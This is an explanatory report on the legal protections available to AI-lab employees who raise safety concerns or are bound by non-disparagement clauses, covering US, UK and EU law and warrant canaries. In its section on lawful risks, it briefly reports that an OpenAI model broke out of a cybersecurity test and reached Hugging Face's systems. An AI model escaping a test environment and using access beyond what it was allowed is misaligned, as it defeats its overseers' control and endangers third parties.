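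The act also excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors, so a researcher who leads a team may have no rights under it. It helps covered workers most against clauses that forbid them to disclose the clauses themselves, because engineers who compare their exit papers are discussing terms of employment. A conversation about whether a model could help someone build a weapon may not qualify, unless the engineers can connect the danger to their own working conditions.

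### Telling a journalist or the public

A few laws protect speech to any audience, but only on narrow subjects. The Speak Out Act, a 2022 federal law, stops courts from enforcing a non-disclosure or non-disparagement clause in a dispute over sexual assault or harassment if the person agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. It would help an AI worker who signed such a clause on her first day and whose manager later harassed her. It doesn't cover a settlement she signs after the dispute arises, or criticism of the company's models.

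California's limits on exit agreements go further. Under Government Code section 12964.5, an employer can't use a separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing information about "unlawful acts in the workplace", including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause that restricts talk about workplace conditions must contain an exception in roughly those words. The employer must also tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. It may still keep the amount it paid secret.

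The section doesn't restrict who may hear the information, so it covers telling a journalist. A former employee could argue that publishing a false safety statement, in breach of SB 53, is an unlawful act in the workplace. The words "any other conduct" support that argument. But relying on it would be a considerable risk, because the section belongs to California's law on discrimination in employment and housing, and a court might decide that it concerns the treatment of workers, not the safety of products.

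Labour law sometimes also protects appeals to the public, if they concern a dispute over working conditions. The Supreme Court limited this protection in 1953, in a case about technicians at a North Carolina television station. During a pay dispute, they handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The station fired them, and the court held that the act did not protect them. A researcher who publicly attacks her employer's model as unsafe seems to be in a similar position.

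Going to the press first can also cost a whistleblower money. Someone whose information leads to a successful SEC case with penalties above $1 million can receive an award, but only if they provided it "voluntarily". Judge Rogers (2026), in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, described a man who told reporters about misconduct at a large company. The SEC investigated because of the news coverage and won its case, but refused him an award because Congress and SEC staff had contacted him before he submitted anything to the agency.

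The court upheld the SEC's rule that telling the press doesn't count as telling the SEC. But it also found that the SEC hadn't properly explained why it wouldn't make an exception for the whistleblower, and told the agency to reconsider. In August 2026 he asked for more time to seek Supreme Court review. The ruling doesn't punish people for talking to reporters, and someone who files with the SEC first, or on the same day, may still receive an award.

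None of these laws protects an AI worker who tells a journalist that a product is lawful but dangerous. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, write that US law has never let employees make such disclosures directly to the public. One reason for caution is that a reporter can't assess a trade secret in confidence as an agency can, and a mistaken public warning is hard to retract. But if an agency ignores a report or has no power to act, the worker has nowhere else to take it.

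### The gap for lawful risks

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the problem remained two years later. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the paper, if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected the warning.

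SB 53 would probably not have helped the employee. The model did escape control, but the employee would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Federal law has long protected only government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", with no such threshold.

### The federal AI whistleblower bill

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Grassley introduced with senators from both parties, would extend similar protection to AI workers in private companies. Current and former employees and contractors could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the U.S. attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem.

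The bill protects reports on three subjects:

- a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI

A worker only needs to reasonably believe that she has seen one of these. If the company retaliates, she can complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

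The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Progress in the House was slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

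Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. If such a law overrode SB 53's employee section without providing an equivalent, staff in California would lose their only specific protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

The most detailed criticism of the Grassley bill in 2026 came from supporters. Gitau and colleagues, who work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the risk research centre CARMA, object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law contains them, and the bill doesn't define them. A company could answer a warning with a token review and then argue that it had responded. The reasonable-belief test reduces this problem, because the worker wouldn't have to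 prove that the response was inadequate. But someone who reports a danger on the day she discovers it could hardly claim that her employer had already failed to respond.

Gitau and colleagues also found gaps in who the bill protects and when. Staff at outside evaluators often test a lab's models under a partnership, without payment from the lab. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so the lab could retaliate against these evaluators without violating it. The bill would also stop a company from using a contract against someone who has already made a protected report, but it wouldn't forbid the company from writing a frightening contract. Gitau and colleagues would add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17. That seems the most important change for this field, because its clauses mostly work by discouraging people from speaking at all.

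Other proposals deal with pay and public disclosure. The bill doesn't mention equity, though equity makes up roughly half of an Anthropic engineer's pay in the self-reported data the proposals cite. The proposals would also protect a worker who goes public after official channels have failed, or when the danger is serious and imminent. That protection wouldn't cover classified information.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

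Even a worker with a clear right to report must show a link between her report and how the company then treated her. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the company holds most of the evidence that might settle it.

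The legal tests are meant to allow for this. SB 53 and the federal bill both require a worker to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. Since 2024, California has gone further for many older labour rights by presuming retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, though the employer can rebut the presumption. SB 53's employee section has no such presumption, and Gitau and colleagues want one in the federal bill.

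These tests work best when a company fires someone soon after a report. They are less useful when the company waits a year, gives her duller work or leaves her out of a share sale it controls. Workers on visas who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. If the worker objected to something lawful and no statute protected her objection, the tests don't matter, because the company could admit that it fired her for speaking up and still win.

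### Challenging the contract itself

A former employee who wants to publicly criticise lawful conduct may have to argue that her promise never bound her. She can make three main arguments under contract law.

One argument against enforcing the promise is that the company gave nothing for it. A contract normally requires each side to give something of value, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI's departing staff already owned their vested units, and letting people keep what they own doesn't usually count as consideration for a new promise. OpenAI could reply that the units were always conditional, since the equity agreement required leavers to sign a general release. But that requirement arguably entitled OpenAI to a waiver of legal claims, not a ban on criticism.

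Small changes to the agreement would defeat this argument. Courts rarely ask whether a payment was generous, so a modest sum, or a promise by OpenAI not to criticise the employee, might have been enough to make the agreement binding. The case is therefore weaker for people with mutual agreements, whom OpenAI did not release in 2024, and for those who signed in return for severance pay, as at Anthropic.

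The employee could also argue that the contract is unconscionable because its terms came as an unfair surprise. California courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, but both the process and the terms must be unfair. The facts at OpenAI seem to support this argument. The equity papers never mentioned the lifelong ban, and employees faced a seven-day deadline and the threat of losing most of their savings. But a judge might think these employees could look after themselves, because they were highly paid, other companies wanted to hire them, and they signed a statement that they had used a lawyer or chosen not to.

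Finally, courts won't enforce a promise that seriously harms the public interest. An employee's argument on this ground is strong when a clause would hide a crime from the police. It is much weaker when the employee wants to publish an essay about a lawful business decision, because courts also value holding people to their agreements. A judge who found part of a clause unacceptable could strike out that part and enforce the rest.

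No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's exit agreement, so these arguments remain untested. Beth Barnes's legal advice was that the agreement was probably unenforceable, and that may well be right. But a former employee who relied on that view would have risked her equity. OpenAI controlled the units, so if it had cancelled them, she would have had to sue to get them back. If a contract requires arbitration, a former employee might face an arbitrator instead of a judge, as Sarah Wynn-Williams did.

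### OpenAI's old terms under these rules

The table applies these rules to the exit contract that OpenAI used until May 2024, for an employee in California.

| Term | What the law does to it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| No disparaging statements to any third party | Rule 21F-17 protects reports to the SEC, and section 1102.5 protects reports of illegality to any agency. California also requires an exception for disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace | The ban on publicly criticising lawful conduct, unless a contract-law defence succeeds |
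| Secrecy about the contract's terms | Vulnerable under labour law while *McLaren Macomb* stands, and under Rule 21F-17 if it discourages someone from showing the contract to the SEC | Secrecy about any sum paid, and possibly the whole clause for supervisors |
| Giving up money that an agency recovers | Probably unlawful if it includes SEC awards, as the Monolith case suggests | Other kinds of recovery, depending on the agency |
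| Loss of vested units for refusing to sign | No whistleblower statute clearly forbids it. The lack of new payment is the best argument | OpenAI's chance to argue that the units were always conditional |
| Seven days to sign | Usually long enough for California's five business days. Too short for a valid waiver of age discrimination claims by anyone aged 40 or over, who must get at least 21 days | Everything except the waiver of age claims |

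Employees might have been better protected by arguing that their vested units were wages, which California employers can't withhold to extract a release. But Gitau and colleagues cite a recent California decision, *Shah v. Skillz*, which held that stock options are not wages. OpenAI's profit units were not options, so a court could treat them differently, though an employee with a week to decide whether to sign could hardly have counted on that.

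SB 53 became law after people signed agreements in 2024, but it forbids enforcing a barred contract as well as writing one. OpenAI would break the law if it tried today to use an old agreement against a current safety employee who had warned the attorney general of a catastrophic risk. A former employee who published an essay calling the company's safety plan reckless would not have this protection. She would have to rely on OpenAI's release from the non-disparagement clause or, if she never received one, on an untested defence in contract law.

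## What do British and European laws let AI workers say?

Google DeepMind put its lifetime ban on criticism into London employment contracts, so British law probably determines how far the ban binds the people who signed. Britain has one whistleblowing law for most industries. Unlike California's general law, it can protect a worker who warns about a danger even when no law has been broken. It also sometimes protects a worker who takes the warning to a newspaper.

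### Section 43J

Under section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a contract term is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The section applies to any agreement between a worker and an employer, including an exit agreement or a settlement in which the worker drops a legal claim. "Worker" here includes people who have left the job.

Section 43J cancels only the part of a clause that blocks a protected disclosure. DeepMind's ban therefore still applies to every other kind of criticism, and how much a researcher can safely say depends on the definition of a protected disclosure.

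The act also forbids employers to dismiss workers for a protected disclosure or subject them to any other "detriment", which can include suing them. *Suing whistleblowers for a breach of confidence is not a viable strategy*, a law firm's note, describes an appeal ruling against an employer that had tried this. The court reasoned that the protection would be meaningless if employers could escape it by suing for breach of confidence. This matters to workers like Sofia Liguori, who had feared a lawsuit from Google more than dismissal.

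### What counts as a protected disclosure

Suppose DeepMind spent one week instead of eight testing whether a model helps people make dangerous pathogens, then released the model. No British law sets a minimum length for such tests, so the decision is lawful. A researcher believes it has put the public in danger and wants to say so.

She first needs a subject on the act's list. The Department for Business and Trade's *Whistleblowing protections against sexual harassment* (2024) gives six:

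- criminal offences
- failure to comply with a legal obligation
- miscarriages of justice
- danger to someone's health and safety
- damage to the environment
- covering up any of these

Sexual harassment became the seventh category of wrongdoing that workers can report on 6 April 2026. The legal obligation that was breached can come from another country's law, so a researcher in London could also report that Google had broken California's SB 53.

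Because the shortened tests were lawful, she would have to rely on danger to health and safety. This category has no minimum number of casualties, and those in danger can include members of the public. But the danger must be present, past or "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a future breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who thought the model had a 2% chance of contributing to a pandemic would struggle to meet that standard. She could reply that exposing people to a serious risk already endangers them, much as a driver with faulty brakes endangers passengers even if they arrive safely. That seems the better reading for health and safety, but it is untested for AI models.

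The worker must also disclose information. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific facts to point towards one of the listed wrongs. "The company is reckless about biology" would probably not qualify, but "We had one week for tests that took eight last time, and we never finished the pathogen questions" could.

Under British law, a whistleblower must reasonably believe that her information concerns a type of wrongdoing listed in the law and that disclosing it is in the public interest, according to a government factsheet on the *Employment Rights Act 2025*. She doesn't have to be right, but a tribunal would judge a specialist's belief partly by what a specialist ought to have known, so a researcher who ignored results that contradicted her could lose protection.

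Public interest generally means that the wrongdoing affects people other than the worker. Tribunals can also consider how serious the wrongdoing is and who is responsible. A warning about a model with millions of users should easily meet this test, but a complaint about the worker's own bonus might not. Since 2013, a worker who makes a disclosure in bad faith has kept the protection, though her compensation can be reduced by up to 25%.

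### Who may hear it

Whether a disclosure is protected can depend on whom the worker tells. Protection is easiest to get when she tells her employer, because the act adds no further conditions. She can also tell a lawyer while seeking legal advice.

A worker can also report to a "prescribed person", one of the regulators and other recipients on a list that the government maintains. She must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the recipient's remit. Britain has no general AI regulator, but the Health and Safety Executive can take reports about dangers to the public from people's work, which arguably includes releasing a model. Members of Parliament are also on the list and can take reports about any matter within another recipient's remit.

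Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* sets stricter conditions for telling the press. The researcher must reasonably believe that what she discloses is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. One of three further conditions must also hold:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person.
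- No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes her employer will hide or destroy evidence if she tells it first.
- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

If the failure is "exceptionally serious", she doesn't need any of these three, but the requirements about truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply. A risk of mass casualties sounds exceptionally serious, but she would have to speak before she knew whether a tribunal agreed.

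Her safest course is to report the shortened tests inside DeepMind, then to an MP or regulator, and to approach a journalist only if none of them acts. If she met the conditions at each stage, neither her confidentiality clause nor the ban on criticism could stop her. An American colleague would have no comparable right to tell a journalist about a danger that broke no law. She could lose her protection if she sold the story, because payment for an interview or a memoir could count as personal gain.

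### Could Google enforce the DeepMind clause?

Much of what DeepMind's critics want to say falls outside section 43J. A former employee might argue that a published safety plan is weak, or that Google should not work for the Pentagon. Neither opinion necessarily discloses facts about a listed wrong, so whether she could express it would depend on ordinary contract law.

A former DeepMind researcher would find it harder than OpenAI's former staff to argue that she got nothing new in return for her promises, because she made them in return for a job. She might argue that a lifelong ban is an unreasonable restraint of trade, but courts mostly apply that doctrine to limits on where people may work. This argument would therefore be stronger for someone whose new job is to evaluate AI companies than for someone who only wants to write an essay.

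Google would also have trouble getting much from a lawsuit. To win substantial damages, it would have to show that the criticism had cost it money. An injunction would be more useful, but section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it harder to get one before trial. Courts must pay particular regard to freedom of expression, and normally can't stop publication at that stage unless the claimant is likely to win.

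British courts sometimes enforce non-disclosure agreements. In *ABC v Telegraph* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing harassment allegations covered by such agreements, partly because the employees had settled their claims with independent legal advice. DeepMind's recruits accepted the ban as a condition of employment, before any dispute, so a court might be less willing to hold them to it.

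The Google executive's assurance that the company won't enforce the clause against former staff may have some legal force. English courts can stop a company from going back on such an assurance when someone has relied on it, though the company can often withdraw it for the future by giving reasonable notice. A former employee who publishes an essay today therefore has a better defence than she had before the staff protest, but if she waits, Google may change its position first.

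Under these rules, Google has little chance of enforcing the clause against a proper safety report and a weak case for suing a former employee over an opinion. The clause is more dangerous for current employees, because the assurance doesn't cover them and an employer can discipline staff without going to court.

### The new rules on harassment and discrimination

Britain is also limiting NDAs, though mainly on subjects other than AI safety. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds section 202A, which voids terms that stop a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination at work, or about how the employer responded. *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a guide by the trade union law firm Thompsons, says these terms include non-disparagement clauses. Under section 202A, unlike section 43J, the worker doesn't have to pass extra tests before telling a journalist.

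Ministers can exempt "excepted agreements", because victims sometimes want confidentiality. The government consulted on the conditions for these agreements from 15 April to 8 July 2026. The new rule will cover only agreements made after it comes into force, according to the government's factsheet, *Non-Disclosure Agreements*.

That had not happened by early December 2026. Only the powers to prepare regulations were in force. A law firm's tracker, Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, gave September 2027 as the starting date, but on 24 November the government moved it to January 2027. The protection will cover workers who experience or see harassment and apply to all new NDAs between workers and employers, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), which also gives the new date.

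The same announcement included a promise that victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. The existing law for victims, which applies to agreements made since October 2025, protects them only when they speak to certain recipients, such as the police, regulators and sources of confidential support.

Bridget Phillipson, the minister for women and equalities, admitted that the workplace protections don't cover freelancers, saying, "We recognise that's a gap" (Jones, 2026, *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson*). The government plans to set out next steps for them in 2027.

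The reform will help AI workers with complaints like the sexual harassment cases at DeepMind that NDAs kept a union officer from describing. Someone who signs a similar agreement after the change will be able to speak about such complaints. Section 202A does not help people who signed the old agreements, nor does it help researchers who object to a model's release, no matter when they signed.

### Wynn-Williams's appeal

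Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook executive whom Meta took to arbitration over her memoir, used the annual Orwell lecture in London to call for a much broader change. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that she welcomed the prime minister's plans but urged him to "make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak". She argued that the people who know about the dangers of AI are inside the technology companies, where parliaments, the press and the law are not.

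She could not discuss her own case. Earlier in the year she had sat silently on stage at the Hay literary festival, on legal advice. She is suing to have the arbitration order lifted and argues that she signed her severance agreement under duress, according to Fortune (2026). Meta calls the lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies of her book.

Making the announced rules retrospective would free people who signed harassment NDAs years ago, but would do little for AI insiders worried about safety, who need the rules to cover safety concerns too. A ban on all NDAs would do that, but it would also remove a contractual protection for model weights and dangerous test results. A narrower law could void non-disparagement clauses where they block criticism about AI safety and leave confidentiality clauses in force. If it applied to existing contracts, it would help the DeepMind staff whose terms Google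 has left unchanged.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union sets minimum protections through its Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which each member state must put into its own law. Under Article 24, no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" can waive or limit these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. Under Article 21, workers aren't liable for a disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to reveal a breach, and this protection covers lawsuits over defamation and trade secrets.

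Ireland, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices, has a similar rule. Section 23 of its *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* voids any term that purports "to prohibit or restrict the making of protected disclosures". It also voids terms that would stop a worker from suing for breach of contract over the consequences of such a disclosure.

The directive covers more people than British law does. Besides employees and former employees, it protects self-employed contractors, volunteers, job applicants and the staff of suppliers. An outside evaluator who found a breach while testing a model would probably qualify, even if the lab wasn't paying for the work.

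A worker can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Article 15 also protects her if she goes public in a few situations. She can do so if she has reported to the authorities and they have failed to take appropriate action in time, normally three months and at most six. She can also go public if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or has little chance of working, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

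### The AI Act and the AI Office's channel

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches only in listed areas of EU law, and AI was not originally one of them. Some AI workers could already use it to report breaches in related areas, such as product safety or data protection. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive to breaches of that act.

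This makes more safety failures reportable. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Cutting pathogen tests from eight weeks to one could be a breach if it left the developer unable to assess the risk properly. The directive also counts conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach, so staff can still report a company that uses a loophole to get around the rule.

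In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the date in Article 87 or the duties for general-purpose models. But postponing any requirement also postpones the protection for reporting a breach of it, because a requirement can't be breached before it applies.

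The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblowing channel that same month. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and an encrypted inbox lets the office send them questions and updates without learning their identity. The channel opened about eight months before Article 87 took effect, so anyone who used it in that period could rely on confidentiality but not necessarily on protection from retaliation.

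People outside the EU can also use the channel, but their legal protection depends on where they work. If a DeepMind researcher in London reported a breach of the AI Act, the subject of her report would qualify under British law, which covers breaches of foreign obligations. But the AI Office is not one of Britain's prescribed persons, so she would have to meet the same stricter conditions as if she had gone to a newspaper, and would be safer telling DeepMind first.

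### Lawful risks and opinions

Some risks from lawful conduct fall outside both systems. The AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so much of what Liguori objected to falls outside it. It also largely exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so an employee worried about a model the lab uses only internally may have no breach to report. British law could protect that employee if the model endangered people's health or safety. It would not protect a complaint that a company's lobbying was misleading, or that its plans would concentrate too much power, unless the conduct broke a law or fell under another listed subject.

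EU countries can go further than the directive. Ireland's law covers danger to anyone's health or safety, and France's covers threats to the general interest even when no law has been broken. An employee of Mistral, a Paris AI company, may therefore have a stronger right to report a lawful risk than the AI Act alone would give.

Opinions have the least protection. Neither the British act nor the directive gives a researcher a right to say that a published safety plan is too weak, unless she can tie the criticism to facts about a danger or a breach. Someone with inside knowledge could perhaps supply those facts, but would then have to follow the rules about whom to tell first. A former employee who has read only public information and thinks the company is making a mistake would have to rely on the clause being legally weak or on the company's promise not to enforce it.

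## How do warrant canaries work, and are they lawful and reliable?

Someone who signs a self-concealing clause cannot explain their silence. Internet companies can be in the same position when a government demands a customer's data and forbids them to mention it. A company with a warrant canary states that it has received no such demand, then hints at one by no longer saying so. The idea dates from 2002, long before anyone tried it with AI lab staff. Companies have had mixed results.

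### From gag order to missing statement

In the United States, a secret demand is often a national security letter, which the FBI can use to get records from phone, internet and financial companies. The letter can cover who holds an account and whom they contacted, but not what they wrote. No judge has to approve it first. To get the content of messages, the government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), usually by applying to a court that oversees intelligence surveillance.

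A gag order often comes with these demands. To attach one to a national security letter, a senior FBI official must certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company then may not "disclose to any person" that the FBI asked for the records. Nicholas Merrill, the head of a small internet provider, challenged one of these letters in 2004 but could not reveal that he was behind the lawsuit until 2010 (Wexler, 2014, *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*).

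Suppose a small email provider publishes a statement on the first day of every quarter. On 1 January it writes that it has never received a national security letter. A letter and a gag order arrive on 10 February. The provider leaves the January statement online, since it was true on its date, but on 1 April it publishes nothing. A customer who expected a new statement can infer that a letter arrived after 1 January. The customer still doesn't know whose records the FBI wanted, or whether the provider is fighting the demand in court.

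The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recommends that companies wait at least a few months after the period a statement covers before publishing it. According to EFF's *What is a warrant canary?*, this gives a company time to ask a court whether it must renew the statement. Customers learn of a demand months later than they would from a daily canary, but a company that renews every day would have only hours to decide whether to stop publishing the statement or lie.

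### Library signs and signed statements

Steven Schear proposed the idea of warrant canaries in October 2002 on the cypherpunks mailing list, whose members wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. In his version, customers would ask their internet provider whether anyone had accessed their data. He reasoned that courts can't order a provider to give a customer false information, as quoted in a footnote in Technically Private's *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*. His scheme would have revealed much more than today's canaries do, because a provider that refused to answer a customer would have identified that customer as the target.

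Librarians used a simpler version the same year. Boing Boing (2002) reported that the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI monitor library internet terminals and forbade librarians to tell anyone. Jessamyn West, a librarian, drew up five "technically legal" signs. The best known stated that the FBI had not been there and asked visitors to watch closely for the sign's removal. Scoop's *US Librarians Strike Back* reprinted the signs and gave the legal theory that "it's only illegal to say they've been there if it's true". West later wrote in *The FBI, and whether they’ve been here or not* that she hadn't invented the idea.

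A paper sign is easy to put back up, and a web page is even easier to fake. In 2006 rsync.net, an American cloud storage company, began publishing what seems to have been the first commercial canary. Its several protections against forgery included a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An agency that took over the website could not sign a new statement without the key.

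Rsync.net also included a recent news headline, which showed that the statement was not written before the news appeared. Without the headline, an agency could make the company sign a year's worth of statements in one afternoon and then release them on schedule. *Secrecy and Search and Seizures* (2008), a post on a Harvard blog, described a storage provider's notice that combined a signature with a news snippet. Rsync.net also kept copies in several countries.

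More companies adopted canaries after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about government surveillance. Apple published one in November 2013, and the blogging service Tumblr followed in February 2014. That April, *The NSA Has Not Been Here* (Gilens, 2014) described technology companies as increasingly experimenting with them. In August 2014, the storage company SpiderOak began posting an "All Clear!" message every six months. Three people in different places had to sign each message, so an agency could fake one only by forcing all three to sign.

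These protections show who signed a statement and roughly when, but not whether it is true. If the people who hold the keys lie, by choice or because a court forces them to, the signature will still be valid and the headline will still be current. A canary's reliability therefore depends partly on whether a government can order someone to keep publishing it.

### Can a government force a company to lie?

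The American argument for canaries relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag. Eugene Volokh's *The Law of Compelled Speech* quotes the passage from the ruling that allows forced affirmation "only on even more immediate and urgent grounds than silence". In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the court held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their licence plates.

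Those cases were about beliefs, whereas a canary is a statement of fact. Courts sometimes let governments require factual statements from businesses, such as health warnings on cigarette packets. But EFF points out that courts have tended to require at least that the statement be true. It cites Planned Parenthood's challenge to a rule that doctors must tell patients seeking abortions about an increased risk of suicidal thoughts, which failed because Planned Parenthood didn't show that the information was untruthful, misleading or irrelevant. A false canary would fail that test. In 2015 EFF wrote that it knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech.

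Wexler expected courts to apply strict scrutiny to an order forcing a company to keep publishing a false canary. Under this test, the government must prove that a measure serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. National security is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about tailoring. Since 2014 the government has let companies under gag orders report demands in broad ranges, such as 0–249. A company could argue that switching from "none" to such a range would protect investigations well enough without forcing it to lie. The government could reply that the switch would reveal the first demand.

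Wexler also gave a reason the government might win. An order that forbids speech in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts are deeply suspicious of such orders. If judges upheld gag orders despite treating them as prior restraints, she argued, they should allow forced canaries too. That condition has since nearly been met. In *Under Seal v. Jefferson Sessions* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the gag on national security letters. The chief judge wrote separately to make clear that the court had assumed the gag was a prior restraint.

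The passage from *Barnette* answers Wexler's argument well. If forced affirmation needs stronger grounds than forced silence, a ruling that the government may require silence doesn't show that it may also require a lie. But a judge who has just read classified evidence about a terrorism investigation may still decide that the grounds are strong enough to require one.

### Is falling silent a disclosure?

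Even if no court can make a company renew its canary, the government might prosecute the company for letting it lapse. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, reported in 2014 that every lawyer he had asked expected letting a canary lapse to have the same legal consequences as openly announcing the government's demand. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in 2015 that courts generally aren't impressed by the reasoning behind canaries, and that he could easily imagine a secret warrant that also forbade a company to trigger its canary. A lawyer who spoke to Technically Private compared canaries to the way people without legal training imagine the law works.

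There is a strong case that removing a canary counts as disclosure, because a company publishes one so that readers will infer from its absence that the company has received a secret order. Suppose a man tells his neighbour, "If my porch light is off, the police have been here and told me to keep quiet." If he later leaves the light off, few judges would accept that he has disclosed nothing. The gag on national security letters forbids disclosure "to any person" and doesn't limit this to disclosure in words.

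Supporters reply that a gag order binds a company only after it arrives. EFF notes that no law stops a provider from listing the demands it has not received. This shows that starting a canary is lawful in the United States, but leaves open whether stopping one is lawful.

Wexler offers a better argument, which answers the government's earlier claim that gag orders only stop companies from repeating information the government gave them. A company with a canary was already speaking about the subject before any agent arrived, so a gag order interrupts its speech. A court persuaded by this might scrutinise the order more closely, but could still uphold it.

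A company that receives a demand would therefore deceive its customers by renewing the canary and might break the law by dropping it. EFF advises companies in this position to hire a lawyer and ask a court to rule that they need not publish false information. It prefers this to civil disobedience, partly because a ruling would set a precedent.

No court is known to have decided whether a canary is lawful, though Schneier suggested that a case could have taken place under seal, without outsiders knowing. No American company is known to have been punished for dropping one. Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, still called the idea a "high-school trick" that would not fool judges, but he conceded that canaries seemed to be working so far.

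The case of Lavabit, an encrypted email service, is some evidence that the government may tolerate hints. In 2013 its founder, Ladar Levison, received secret orders for customer records. He shut the service down and posted a message complaining that laws passed by Congress kept him from speaking freely. Journalists correctly guessed the reason. A court held Levison in contempt for delaying compliance with the orders, not for the hint. Prosecutors may also prefer to ignore a lapsed canary, since charging the company would confirm what the gag order was meant to hide.

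### What *Twitter v. Garland* decided

The closest American case arose from a draft report that Twitter sent the FBI in April 2014, covering the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. Twitter wanted to publish exact totals, including "zero" for any type of demand it had not received, or else narrow ranges such as 1–99. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued.

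While the case was under way, Congress put the government's reporting bands into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A company bound by a gag order can report each main type of demand separately every six months, in bands of 500 or 1,000. It can instead combine all types into one total and report that in bands of 250 every six months or 100 once a year.

Every set of bands starts at zero. The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) gives the example of a company that has received four FISA orders but no national security letters. If the company uses bands of 500, it must report between 0 and 499 letters and can't state that it received none.

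The appeals court ruled for the government. It applied strict scrutiny and relied mainly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see. The judges accepted that precise figures would help hostile states and terrorists work out which services American agencies were watching and which were safe to use. They also accepted that other companies would publish similar figures if Twitter could, which would give adversaries a much fuller picture.

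Judge Lawrence VanDyke, who agreed with the result, explained that if the lowest band began at one instead of zero, adversaries could tell whether surveillance of a service had started. A lapsed canary reveals the same thing, so his reasoning suggests that the government would have a serious argument against canaries too.

But the case did not settle whether warrant canaries are lawful. It concerned what a company could disclose about demands it had received. The court didn't decide whether the government could stop a company from truthfully saying it had received no demands, or force a company that had received one to deny it.

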